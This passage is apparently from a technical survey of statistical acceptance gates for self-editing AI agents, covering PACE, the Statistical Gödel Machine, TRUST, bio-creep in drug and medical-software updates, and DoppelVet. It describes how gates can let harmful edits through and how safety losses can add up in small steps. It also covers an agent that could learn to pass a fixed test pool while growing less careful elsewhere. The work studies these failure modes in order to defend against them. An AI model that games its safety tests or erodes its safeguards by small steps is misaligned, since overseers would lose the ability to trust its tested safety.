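It would be natural to expect a stricter gate to produce a better agent. Hu and Tang compared the greedy gate with three alternatives on 16 and 64 items:

- a gate that required a significant result on McNemar's test;
- a gate that chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half;
- a gate that used earlier trial runs to estimate how good proposals usually are, and adjusted each candidate's measured gain accordingly.

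None of these gates beat the greedy gate over whole runs. With 16 items, the split-half gate finished 1.6 points below it and the adjusted gate 2.1 points below, although chance could explain both differences. On TREC, the McNemar gate trailed the greedy gate by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often brings a large real improvement, but 16 items are usually too few to prove it.

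The gates compare differently on harmful edits than on final accuracy. Across the four combinations of model and task, with 16 items and eight runs each, the greedy gate accepted 69 edits, of which 19 lowered held-out accuracy. The McNemar gate accepted three, none of them harmful. Final accuracy counts a missed gain and an accepted loss of the same size equally, which is reasonable for question sorting. For a safety test, many operators would give up some improvement to avoid the 19 losses. However, three accepted edits are too few to estimate the McNemar gate's error rate.

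Using new items in every round did not help the greedy gate either. In a small trial on TREC with 64 items and three runs, the gate accepted 33 edits with fresh items, for a final gain of 14.4 points, compared with 16 edits and 21.3 points with reused items. This may be because later candidates have to beat the incumbent's lucky score when items are reused. Fresh items remove this barrier, so each bad candidate gets a new chance to be lucky. The trial is too small to establish this, but fresh items probably work best with a rule that also controls errors.

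Fresh items also help check a loop's progress. Hu and Tang scored the founder and a late incumbent on 64 items that the gate had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that the loop with 16 items used on its candidates. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An operator could do the same with safety tests to see whether the incumbent is still as safe as the founder. An error of almost six points is too large for most safety tolerances, so the check would need many more than 64 cases.

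### PACE: testing by betting

A gate can save money by looking at the results after every test item and stopping once they are clear. With an ordinary significance test, each look is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. ZayxShawn designed PACE to avoid this problem. It treats the evidence for a candidate as winnings in a betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 for each new candidate.
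2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same item. If both pass or both fail, go to the next item.
3. Stake half of the wealth on the candidate. If only the candidate passes, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent passes, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the wealth must reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to only 17.1, but eight bring it to 25.6. A candidate that loses once needs ten wins.

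The threshold works because nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the items on which they differ. The average wealth after the next bet is then at most $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$ times the current wealth. If a gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the average final wealth is at most 1 and at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20. That chance is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however often we check the results. Statisticians call this Ville's inequality.

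ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts, using 40 items for the gate and 120 separate items to measure the true effect of each accepted edit. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. On mathematics problems, the greedy gate accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate items. PACE accepted only the real improvement.

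In the other experiment, no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied from run to run. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on the same problems, and 72% to 100% of those edits did not help. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. The weakest model lost 4.9 points under the greedy gate and nothing under PACE.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE in the first experiment, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring evidence at all. Stopping early let PACE use about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate. The greedy gate's damage to the weakest model may not be typical, since Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in early runs but not in the larger study they planned in advance. They also note that with 16 items, PACE seldom collects enough wins to accept any edit.

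PACE limits the chance of accepting a bad candidate to 5% per candidate, so 200 bad candidates could still produce up to ten false acceptances on average. The guarantee also assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the candidate. If the gate first picks the best of several candidates on the same items, a worthless candidate can win more than half of its bets. ZayxShawn proves the 5% limit for one candidate at a time and relies on experiments to show what happens when a loop reuses its items.

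### An error budget for the whole run

To limit errors over a whole run, a gate can start with a total error budget $\delta$ and spend part of it on each decision. If the chance of a false acceptance at decision $t$ is at most $\alpha_t$, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false acceptance}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \cdots \le \delta.$$

Splitting the budget equally is simple, but someone has to know the number of decisions in advance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, describe the Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with statistical evidence and can run indefinitely. A cheap screening step chooses which candidates get a formal test. The $k$-th formal test then gets the level

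$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

The tests receive 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the budget, and these fractions never add up to more than 1.

Later tests become very strict. The table shows how much evidence each rule would require if the total budget were 5% and every gate used PACE's half-wealth bet.

| Rule | Level of the test | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, any decision | 5% | 20 | 8 |
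| Equal split over 200 decisions | 0.025% | 4,000 | 21 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, 1st test | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, 10th test | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, 200th test | 0.00012% | 804,000 | 34 |

If the number of items per test stays the same, a gate with this schedule eventually cannot accept any edits. Winning all 16 items on a test brings the wealth to 657, but the sixth test requires 840. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that when the evidence for each decision is bounded and fresh, a gate with a finite error budget accepts only a finite number of edits on average, however long it runs.

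Even before that point, the tests often miss small improvements. Wu and colleagues consider a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons per test. Their test detects the improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% significance level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. A better test would detect it somewhat more often, but no more than 14.6% of the time at that stricter level with 512 comparisons.

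They also simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings. The Statistical Gödel Machine made at least one false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for a gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level without a shared budget. But the Statistical Gödel Machine ended with lower quality and used more test items in all four settings. At least 98.7% of the reduction in runs with false acceptances came from runs in which the other gate's only false acceptances were edits with no effect. The Statistical Gödel Machine counts accepting a useless but harmless edit as an error, so much of its strictness went toward blocking edits that would have done no damage.

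Sengupta (2026) describes a similar approach, SEA, in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. Its gate for harness edits builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and again aims to limit the chance of any false acceptance. Each decision draws on a fixed error budget and leaves a record of the evidence, and the gate can abstain.

Sengupta does not claim that the guarantee holds in practice. The underlying theorems assume that tasks and evaluations come from outside, but a self-evolving agent influences both. That the guarantees still hold in such a loop is a conjecture. Sengupta left the gate out of SEA's live coding runs to save time, so those experiments don't test it. Their gains, from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34 solved problems out of 52, came from other parts of the system.

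### TRUST: limiting the share of bad edits

A gate can accept more improvements if it allows an occasional mistake. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, built TRUST to limit the share of bad edits among those accepted. Let $R$ be the number of accepted edits and $F$ the number of these whose true loss is at least the tolerance $\varepsilon$. TRUST aims to ensure that

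$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R, 1)}\right] \le q,$$

where $q$ is the budget for the whole run.

Each accepted edit makes later tests easier. If TRUST spends an amount $c_t$ of its budget in round $t$ and has already accepted $R_{t-1}$ edits, it tests the next candidate at level

$$\alpha_t = c_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1).$$

With a budget of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first candidate faces a 1% test. After four acceptances, the next candidate faces a 5% test, because a bad edit would then be one of five accepted edits rather than the only one. TRUST also lets a language model assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. The model must do this before the test begins, so the guarantee holds even if poor choices waste the budget.

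Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other gates on three question-answering and programming benchmarks, using two language models. Each run had 30 rounds, a budget of 30% and a tolerance of ten points. The table shows averages across the six combinations of benchmark and model, with five runs each.

| Gate | Accepted edits that did not improve the agent | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 |
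| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |

Of the two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine tested, one accepted no edits and the other accepted three across all its runs. TRUST still rejected 79% to 89% of real improvements, depending on the setting, but its average final gain matched or beat the greedy gate's because it seldom lost earlier gains.

This result is more favourable to strict gates than Hu and Tang's, but Gao and colleagues had 200 validation examples, while Hu and Tang tested their stricter gates with only 16 or 64. The percentages in the table include every accepted edit that failed to improve the agent, even if it did no harm, which is a stricter standard than TRUST's guarantee. PACE had the lowest rate of such edits although it has no guarantee for a whole run, so a limit on each decision may be enough in practice on tasks like these.

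TRUST draws its test tasks from the same pool in every round, so its guarantee needs an assumption about reuse. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much better than its true quality a bad edit may appear because of reuse. The main experiment sets $\beta$ to 0.01, which assumes that an edit with a true loss of ten points or more still scores at least eight points worse, on average, on tasks the gate has used before. TRUST then requires extra evidence to allow for the two-point difference.

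Gao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently check this assumption from a loop's own data. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final scores were 1 to 5 points too high with 256 items, so an allowance of two points for 200 examples could be too small. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and measured different biases. If the allowance is too small, the 30% limit is no longer proven.

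For safety, a limit on the share of bad edits seems too weak. If an agent accepts 20 edits and 30% are unacceptable, it has six serious losses. Wu and colleagues chose to limit the chance of any false acceptance because a single harmful edit can permanently damage the agent. That reasoning applies more strongly to leaked records or deleted files than to a lower math score.

### Betting on safety

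PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine have the same problem as SAGE when applied to a safety test. Their null hypothesis, the claim a test is designed to refute, is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so they would never accept a coding edit that leaves refusals unchanged.

Under a proof-of-harm rule, we would instead bet on the incumbent and reject the candidate once the wealth reached 20. A candidate could then break seven safety cases, repair none and still pass, because seven wins for the incumbent raise the wealth only to 17.1.

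For a proof-of-safety rule, the null hypothesis must be that the candidate is unacceptably worse. TRUST already uses this form for its single quality score. For pass-or-fail safety cases, let $D$ be 1 if the edit repairs a case, 0 if it leaves the result unchanged and −1 if it breaks the case. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a stake $\eta$, TRUST's rule for updating the wealth $E$, without the correction for reuse, becomes

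$$E \leftarrow E\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{D + \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}\right).$$

If the true loss is $\varepsilon$ or more, $D$ averages $-\varepsilon$ or less. The bet then has no expected profit, so an unacceptable candidate again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20.

Unchanged cases now count as evidence. With a tolerance of two percentage points and a stake of half the wealth, each unchanged case raises the wealth by about 1%, and 296 of them are enough for acceptance. A broken case halves the wealth, and about 68 more unchanged cases are needed to recover the loss. An edit unrelated to safety can therefore pass, but only after a few hundred cases have shown that it doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

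### Several safety behaviours over a whole run

PACE, the Statistical Gödel Machine and TRUST each evaluate a candidate by one score, so none of them gives separate guarantees for refusals, privacy and file deletion. SEA's gate takes the same approach as the Statistical Gödel Machine. The Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues allow several safety constraints, but their guarantee covers only a single decision.

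These methods can be combined. Give decision $t$ a level $\alpha_t$, with all the levels adding up to at most $\delta$. Keep a separate wealth for each safety test, and accept the candidate only if every one of them reaches $1/\alpha_t$. By Berger's argument about fabric, a candidate that is unacceptably worse on any behaviour then passes with probability at most $\alpha_t$. Adding up the decisions gives

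$$\Pr(\text{ever accepting an edit that is unacceptably worse on any test}) \le \sum_t \alpha_t \le \delta.$$

The gate therefore has to divide its budget among the decisions but not among the safety tests.

Dividing a 5% budget equally among 200 decisions raises the required wealth from 20 to 4,000. With the same tolerance and stake, a harmless edit then needs 817 unchanged cases on each safety test instead of 296, which is less than three times as many even though the budget now covers 200 decisions.

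Supplying fresh test cases is the greater burden. If the gate never used a case twice, checking 200 harmless edits against ten safety tests would take about 1.6 million cases. Some theoretical guarantees require less data, but they still need new data. For example, the adoption rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* needs new reference data after each accepted edit.

Wu and colleagues allowed test images to be reused across decisions when they applied their gate to training an image classifier. They kept a fixed pool of 49,968 images for formal tests. For each decision, they fixed the candidate first, then drew 25,000 comparisons at random from the pool. The gate accepted one candidate, which won 3,941 comparisons and lost 954, and rejected the next, which won 401 and lost 405. Reusing images is valid here because the guarantee concerns accuracy on that pool, and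 each new random sample represents the pool fairly regardless of earlier tests.

A veto gate could draw its safety cases from a large fixed pool in the same way. It would still have to run both versions of the agent 1.6 million times, but it would need only thousands of different cases for each behaviour. The guarantee would cover only the cases in the pool. If details of the failures reached the agent, it could learn to refuse exactly those requests and become less careful with others, and the guarantee would still hold for the pool. A pool of 100 cases would offer little protection even with perfect statistics.

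The error budget also covers only losses at least as large as the tolerance, so it doesn't prevent a long series of smaller ones.

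## Small permitted losses that add up

Suppose a gate lets each edit lower the refusal rate by up to two percentage points compared with the incumbent, and suppose it never makes a mistake. An agent that starts by refusing 98% of harmful requests may refuse 96% after one accepted edit and 94% after two. After 25 accepted edits, it may refuse only 48%. If $a_0$ is the founder and $a_T$ is the version after $T$ accepted edits, a gate with tolerance $\varepsilon_k$ on safety test $k$ guarantees only that

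$$s_k(a_T) \ge s_k(a_0) - T\varepsilon_k.$$

An error budget can't prevent this decline, because none of the 25 decisions was an error. A tolerance of zero would prevent it, but a gate that requires proof of safety would then reject nearly every harmless edit. The gate can instead compare candidates with something other than the incumbent, or limit the total loss over the run.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

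Once a disease has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with an existing one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. If the new drug passes, it can become the comparison drug in the next trial, and each generation can be slightly worse than the last. Statisticians call this bio-creep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that it can happen with coronary stents and artificial valves when researchers test each generation only against earlier ones.

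Statisticians disagree about how often small permitted losses add up across drug trials. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials, one against a placebo and ten against an approved drug. A new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's effect. Ineffective or harmful drugs rarely passed unless a drug's effect changed between trials, for example because fewer of the later patients responded to any drug of that type. But *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) found that the risk could be great even when each drug's effect stayed constant. It used a stricter definition of harm, which included approving an antibiotic that works but is meaningfully less effective than the best one available. That definition is closer to what a safety test needs, since an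 agent that still refuses most harmful requests may have become much less safe.

The evidence from real trials is also mixed. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than the standard ones. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials. They calculated that if 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard, about 52% of those that passed would still be worse.

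The rate of decline also depends on which edits the agent proposes. If their effects on refusals are spread evenly between a loss of four points and a gain of four, a gate with a two-point tolerance accepts edits that gain one point on average. If the effects are spread evenly between a loss of four points and no change, the accepted edits lose one point on average, so 25 of them would lose about 25 points in total. The second case may be more realistic for agents that learn only from ordinary tasks, since learning from such tasks made the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study more compliant with harmful requests.

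### Which version should an update have to match?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved medical software only in a fixed form, so every later change needed a new review. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under a protocol agreed in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what such a protocol should require.

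The updates are treated as a long sequence of statistical tests and judged by the tolerance-plus-gain criterion, which permits a small loss on one measure if another improves. This criterion doesn't prevent decline over several updates. One update can lose four points on the first measure and gain one on the second, and the next can do the reverse, which leaves both measures three points lower.

Feng and colleagues compare two simple policies and two with error control:

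- Baseline compares each update with the initial version, at the 5% level.
- Reset compares it with the latest approved version, also at the 5% level.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares it with every version approved so far.
- BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more errors when the software is improving.

Under BAC, an approval is bad if the update fails the criterion against any earlier approved version, so a slow decline counts as an error even if each step was small. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. It tests an update against the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full error level, by Berger's argument about fabric. Each update uses part of the error budget, and that part becomes available again once the update's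 tests leave the window.

BABR divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer that makes real improvements is allowed more bad approvals. If BABR counted all approvals instead of new benchmarks, a manufacturer could raise its allowance by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

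### Five simulations of software updates

Feng and colleagues simulated software that detects a disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The tolerance was five points on each. BAC and BABR had an error limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds, and they ran each simulation 50 times.

In the first simulation, each update the manufacturer proposed was 2.5 points worse than the version in use on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table shows average results, and the counts include the initial version.

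| Policy | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: versions approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial version | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

Under Reset, sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points in the first simulation. Baseline prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation, where the initial version was so weak that an update could beat it and still be far worse than the version in use. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

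Two further simulations measured how much this protection slows improvement when updates are good. In one, the manufacturer retrained the software on a growing set of patients for 40 rounds. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%, but BAC and BABR got there more slowly. Averaged over the run, their sensitivity was 82.5%, compared with 84.0% for Reset and 92.2% for a policy that approved everything. In the other, every proposal was four points better on both measures than the latest approved version. Average sensitivity over the 20 rounds was 75.3% under BAC, 75.7% under BABR, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% when every update was approved.

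The last simulation let the software's performance vary over time. BAC still kept bad approvals rare as long as the proposed version was always worse than the one in use. When the two versions alternated as the better one, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the initial version.

The guarantee also applies only within each window, so errors can accumulate from one window to the next when windows are short. If the window were endless, approvals would eventually stop, as under the Statistical Gödel Machine. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

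### One sequence of edits under four reference points

A gate on a safety test can also compare the candidate with the incumbent, the founder, the best version so far or a fixed floor. Suppose the founder refuses 90% of harmful requests and eight edits follow, each improving task performance. Edit 1 raises the refusal rate by six percentage points, edit 2 doesn't change it, and each of the other six lowers it by two. The tolerance is two points and the floor is 85%.

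All measurements are exact except the one after edit 1, when the agent actually refuses 96% of the requests but scores 99% by luck. This error matters only if the gate reuses the best version's old score instead of testing that version again, so the table shows both methods.

| Edit | Effect on refusals | Incumbent | Founder | Best so far, old score | Best so far, run again | Floor of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
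| Start | | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | +6 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | rejected | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | −2 | 94 | 94 | rejected | 94 | 94 |
| 4 | −2 | 92 | 92 | rejected | rejected | 92 |
| 5 | −2 | 90 | 90 | rejected | rejected | 90 |
| 6 | −2 | 88 | 88 | rejected | rejected | 88 |
| 7 | −2 | 86 | rejected | rejected | rejected | 86 |
| 8 | −2 | 84 | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

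With the incumbent as the reference, the gate accepts everything, and refusals would keep falling if more such edits followed.

Comparing with the founder stops the decline at 88%, but only after the agent has lost the whole six-point gain from edit 1. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends a similar anchor for drugs, with margins based at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials. American law uses such an anchor for medical devices. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, if the existing device has changed under an approved plan, only the version from before those changes can be used for the comparison. This prevents a chain of comparisons from one device to the next, although it doesn't govern the updates themselves.

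A fixed minimum score also lets the agent lose earlier gains, but unlike a minimum set at the first version's score, it doesn't depend on how good that version was.

Comparing with the best version so far protects most of the gain, but with the old score of 99% the gate requires 97%. It then rejects edit 2, which does no harm, and would reject every later edit that left refusals at 96%. Drug trials can have the same problem, so *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* recommends both using the best available treatment as the standard and correcting for bias in the estimate of its effect. An agent's operator can more simply rerun the best version on the same cases as the candidate. BAC's comparison with every approved version has the same effect, without anyone having to know which version was best. With several safety tests, it also works when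 one version was best at refusals and another at privacy.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) use another standard that can only rise. Each update must beat the original model by a margin that grows by a fixed 0.01 after every approval, so a lucky score can raise the standard by only that much. This would be too demanding for an ordinary safety test, because a coding edit shouldn't have to improve refusals, but it could suit a founding agent whose safety needs repair.

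### A budget for the total loss

An operator may be willing to accept some decline if the total stays small. One way to arrange this is to add up the losses. Let $G$ be the sum of all gains on a safety test over the run and $L$ the sum of all losses. The final score is then

$$s_k(a_T) = s_k(a_0) + G - L,$$

so a gate that stops accepting losses when $L$ reaches a budget $B$ keeps the final score at or above $s_k(a_0) + G - B$. Gains don't refill the budget. With a budget of four points, the gate would accept edits 3 and 4 in the example and reject the next four, leaving refusals at 92%.

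This works with exact scores, but noise quickly uses up the budget. With 100 runs per version and a failure rate of 5%, the measured difference between two equally safe versions has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the gate counts measured losses and ignores measured gains, a harmless edit uses up about 1.2 points on average, so three or four harmless edits would exhaust a four-point budget.

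The gate could instead divide the budget into small tolerances, which would be 0.16 points each for 25 accepted edits. By the calculation used earlier for the proof-of-safety rule, showing that one harmless edit stays within that tolerance takes about 585,000 runs per version. Comparing a candidate directly with the founder, with a tolerance of four points, takes about 940 if the candidate is as safe as the founder. If the candidate has already lost two of the four points, the comparison takes roughly four times as many runs, still far fewer than proving that each small step was safe.

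If even this requires too much testing for every candidate, the operator can run a smaller comparison with the incumbent for each edit and test the current version against the founder from time to time. Small losses become easier to detect as they accumulate. If an edit raises the failure rate from 5% to 5.5%, detecting the loss with 80% power takes about 25,000 runs per version. After 20 edits that each add half a percentage point, the failure rate is 15%, and about 110 runs per version are enough to detect the difference from the founder.

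The schedule determines how far the agent can decline between these tests. If each edit may lose up to two points and the test runs after every five accepted edits, the agent can lose ten points before the next test. If it fails that test, the operator has to return to an earlier version that still meets the standard and give up the improvements made since. Replacing the founder with the latest version after every successful test would let small losses add up again, though more slowly, because each test would permit another one.

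### When the users or their tasks change

All these reference points assume that an old version is still as safe as it was when first tested. A founder that recognised last year's scams may miss new ones. Retesting the founder on current cases makes the comparison fair, but if the founder and the candidate have both become less safe, the comparison shows no loss, and only the floor would reveal the problem.

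*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses such changes with a method called learning to approve. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving almost everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software can also decline to make a prediction and refer the patient to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. Feng proves that the average loss from errors and referrals can be kept below this fixed loss plus a chosen margin.

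The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The cost of a referral is known.
- The population changes gradually, so no version's expected error can suddenly rise by more than a known amount.
- Every round provides new cases with correct answers, drawn at random from the current population.

In four simulated settings, some with stable populations and some with changing ones, the version with 12 strategies did as well as or better than the best of four fixed strategies. Feng also tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records, where the software predicted which patients would die in hospital. The initial model's error rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over that time. Learning to approve kept the average loss at about 0.08, close to the 0.075 that came from approving every update. In a third test, the software predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews, and the average error of a model that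 never changed rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. The method did almost as well as the best fixed strategy, repeated testing.

For an agent, declining to predict would mean handing a doubtful task to a person. But the method controls only one average loss, and Feng notes that real applications need to track several measures.

### How far the medical analogy goes

Bio-creep works the same way in drugs, medical software and agents, in that a chain of small permitted losses can add up to a large one. Agents have an advantage, though, because an operator can store the original version and run it again at any time, whereas researchers often can't return to a placebo trial once an effective drug exists.

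New test data is often harder to get for an agent than for a medical prediction model. Hospitals treat new patients every month, which lets Feng, Emerson and Simon test updates only on data collected after the manufacturer proposed them. Running an old prediction model on those patients' records also takes very little compute. An agent loop often reuses one suite of test cases, and running an old agent on new cases can take as much compute as running the candidate.

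Reusing the gate's test suite also favours later versions over the founder, because only the later ones were selected on that suite. Periodic tests against the founder therefore need cases that the gate hasn't used, as Hu and Tang did when they checked their loops.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues show how badly a reused test set can mislead even when the reference stays fixed. They simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed a test on the same 100 cases. Testing each change at the 10% level, with no correction for reuse, led to at least one bad approval in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

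They correct for every sequence of approvals and rejections that could have occurred, and pass the error budget of each approved update on to later tests. This kept the chance of any bad approval within 10%. In another simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, their best procedure approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under a plain Bonferroni correction.

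## Safety losses that the test suite does not record

Running a safety test more often makes its score more precise, but only for the behaviour that the test measures. Suppose an edit makes an agent copy customers' addresses into a public log, and no test checks the log. The edit will not change the agent's scores, however many test cases the gate runs. Paired comparisons, error budgets and checks against the founder would not detect the harm either.

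### Two edits with the same test results

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, turn this problem into a short proof. Let $r(u)$ be everything that a gate reads about an edit $u$, such as its scores and error counts, and let $g$ be the rule that turns those readings into a decision. For any two edits $u$ and $v$,

$$r(u) = r(v) \implies g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).$$

The gate's rule $g$ gets the same input for both edits, so it must accept both or reject both, even if only one is harmful. Moving a threshold changes the rule but not the input, so the new rule must also treat both edits the same way. When test results are noisy, no number of runs can distinguish two edits that have the same chance of producing each possible result.

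One of the paper's examples is a gridworld, a small simulated environment where an agent moves between squares. The agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four edits all earn a task reward of 50 in five steps, and the gate uses only those two numbers. On a hidden safety score, two of the edits get 50 and the other two get 0 because they displace the sushi.

The proof doesn't show how often this happens, so Duan and colleagues ran every possible edit in six gridworlds. In four of them, some harmful edits had the same readings as harmless ones. A gate with a test for displaced objects would have separated the sushi edits, but it would have the same problem with any harm that its tests leave out.

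### Comparing a candidate with a matched alternative

DoppelVet, the system that the paper describes, looks for the missing evidence by comparing the candidate with another edit that the gate can't distinguish from it:

1. Generate variants of the proposed edit, run them from the same starting state, and keep those with exactly the same readings as the candidate.
2. Choose the variant whose visible behaviour differs most from the candidate's.
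3. Show both runs to a language model and ask whether the candidate adds a safety risk compared with the variant. Ask again with the runs in the opposite order, and average the two risk scores.
4. Accept the candidate if the average is low and reject it if it is high. Abstain if the result is unclear or if no suitable variant exists.

In the sushi example, the model receives one run that leaves the sushi alone and one that displaces it. It may detect the difference even though nobody wrote a test for sushi.

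Duan and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random harmful edit gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the gridworlds, nine language models had a mean AUC of 0.762 when they judged the candidate's run alone and 0.940 when they compared it with the alternative. On customer-service conversations, the comparison raised the mean from 0.681 to 0.826.

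The gridworld average combines very different results for different models. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.493 to 0.925, but Claude Opus 5 only improved from 0.994 to 0.996. The comparison added little for a strong model that read the full record of a run, so much of the missing evidence was already in that record. The comparison helped Claude Opus 5 more on the conversations, where its AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.937.

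The researchers also followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-edits in the gridworlds. The table shows the share of runs with each outcome.

| Gate | Accepted a harmful edit | Ever less safe than at the start | Less safe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| One model judges the candidate alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Several critics judge the candidate alone | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
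| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

The 0.43% is two runs out of 464. DoppelVet also accepted about 90% of the safe edits it was offered, so it didn't get this result by rejecting everything.

Gridworlds suit the method unusually well, because the system can search every variant and the harm is visible on the board. The results for agents that handle retail customers are weaker. In a small safety test, DoppelVet chose between two notes for the agent's memory in each of six pairs. The chosen notes led to policy violations in 7 of 126 conversations, and the rejected notes in 27 of 126. But the conversations reused the same six pairs, so the real sample size is six. DoppelVet chose the better note in five pairs and the worse note in one, and random choices would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gives 9%.

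In a larger experiment with 88 choices between notes, in retail and airline conversations, violations occurred in 34 of 176 conversations with DoppelVet and 40 of 176 with the original gate. When the two notes led to different outcomes, DoppelVet picked the safer one 16 times out of 24. Choosing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

The comparison is also only relative. If the candidate and the alternative both leak the same customer's address, the model may correctly rate them as equally risky. DoppelVet therefore works better alongside a veto gate's own safety tests than as a replacement for them.

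### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

The tests can also miss a harm that takes two edits to produce. Suppose one edit to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts in the agent's memory, and another edit adds a company account to that memory. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the company's money.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases with no attacker involved. They used existing self-improvement methods to produce edits to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each pair of edits, they ran the agent on the same request with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. They kept only pairs for which the original agent was safe and each edit alone was safe and useful. They counted a failure only if it appeared just in the run with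 both edits and the record of that run showed that the combination had caused it. The second condition is needed because random variation could also produce one failure after three safe runs.

| Benchmark | Cases in which each edit was safe alone | Unsafe with both edits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
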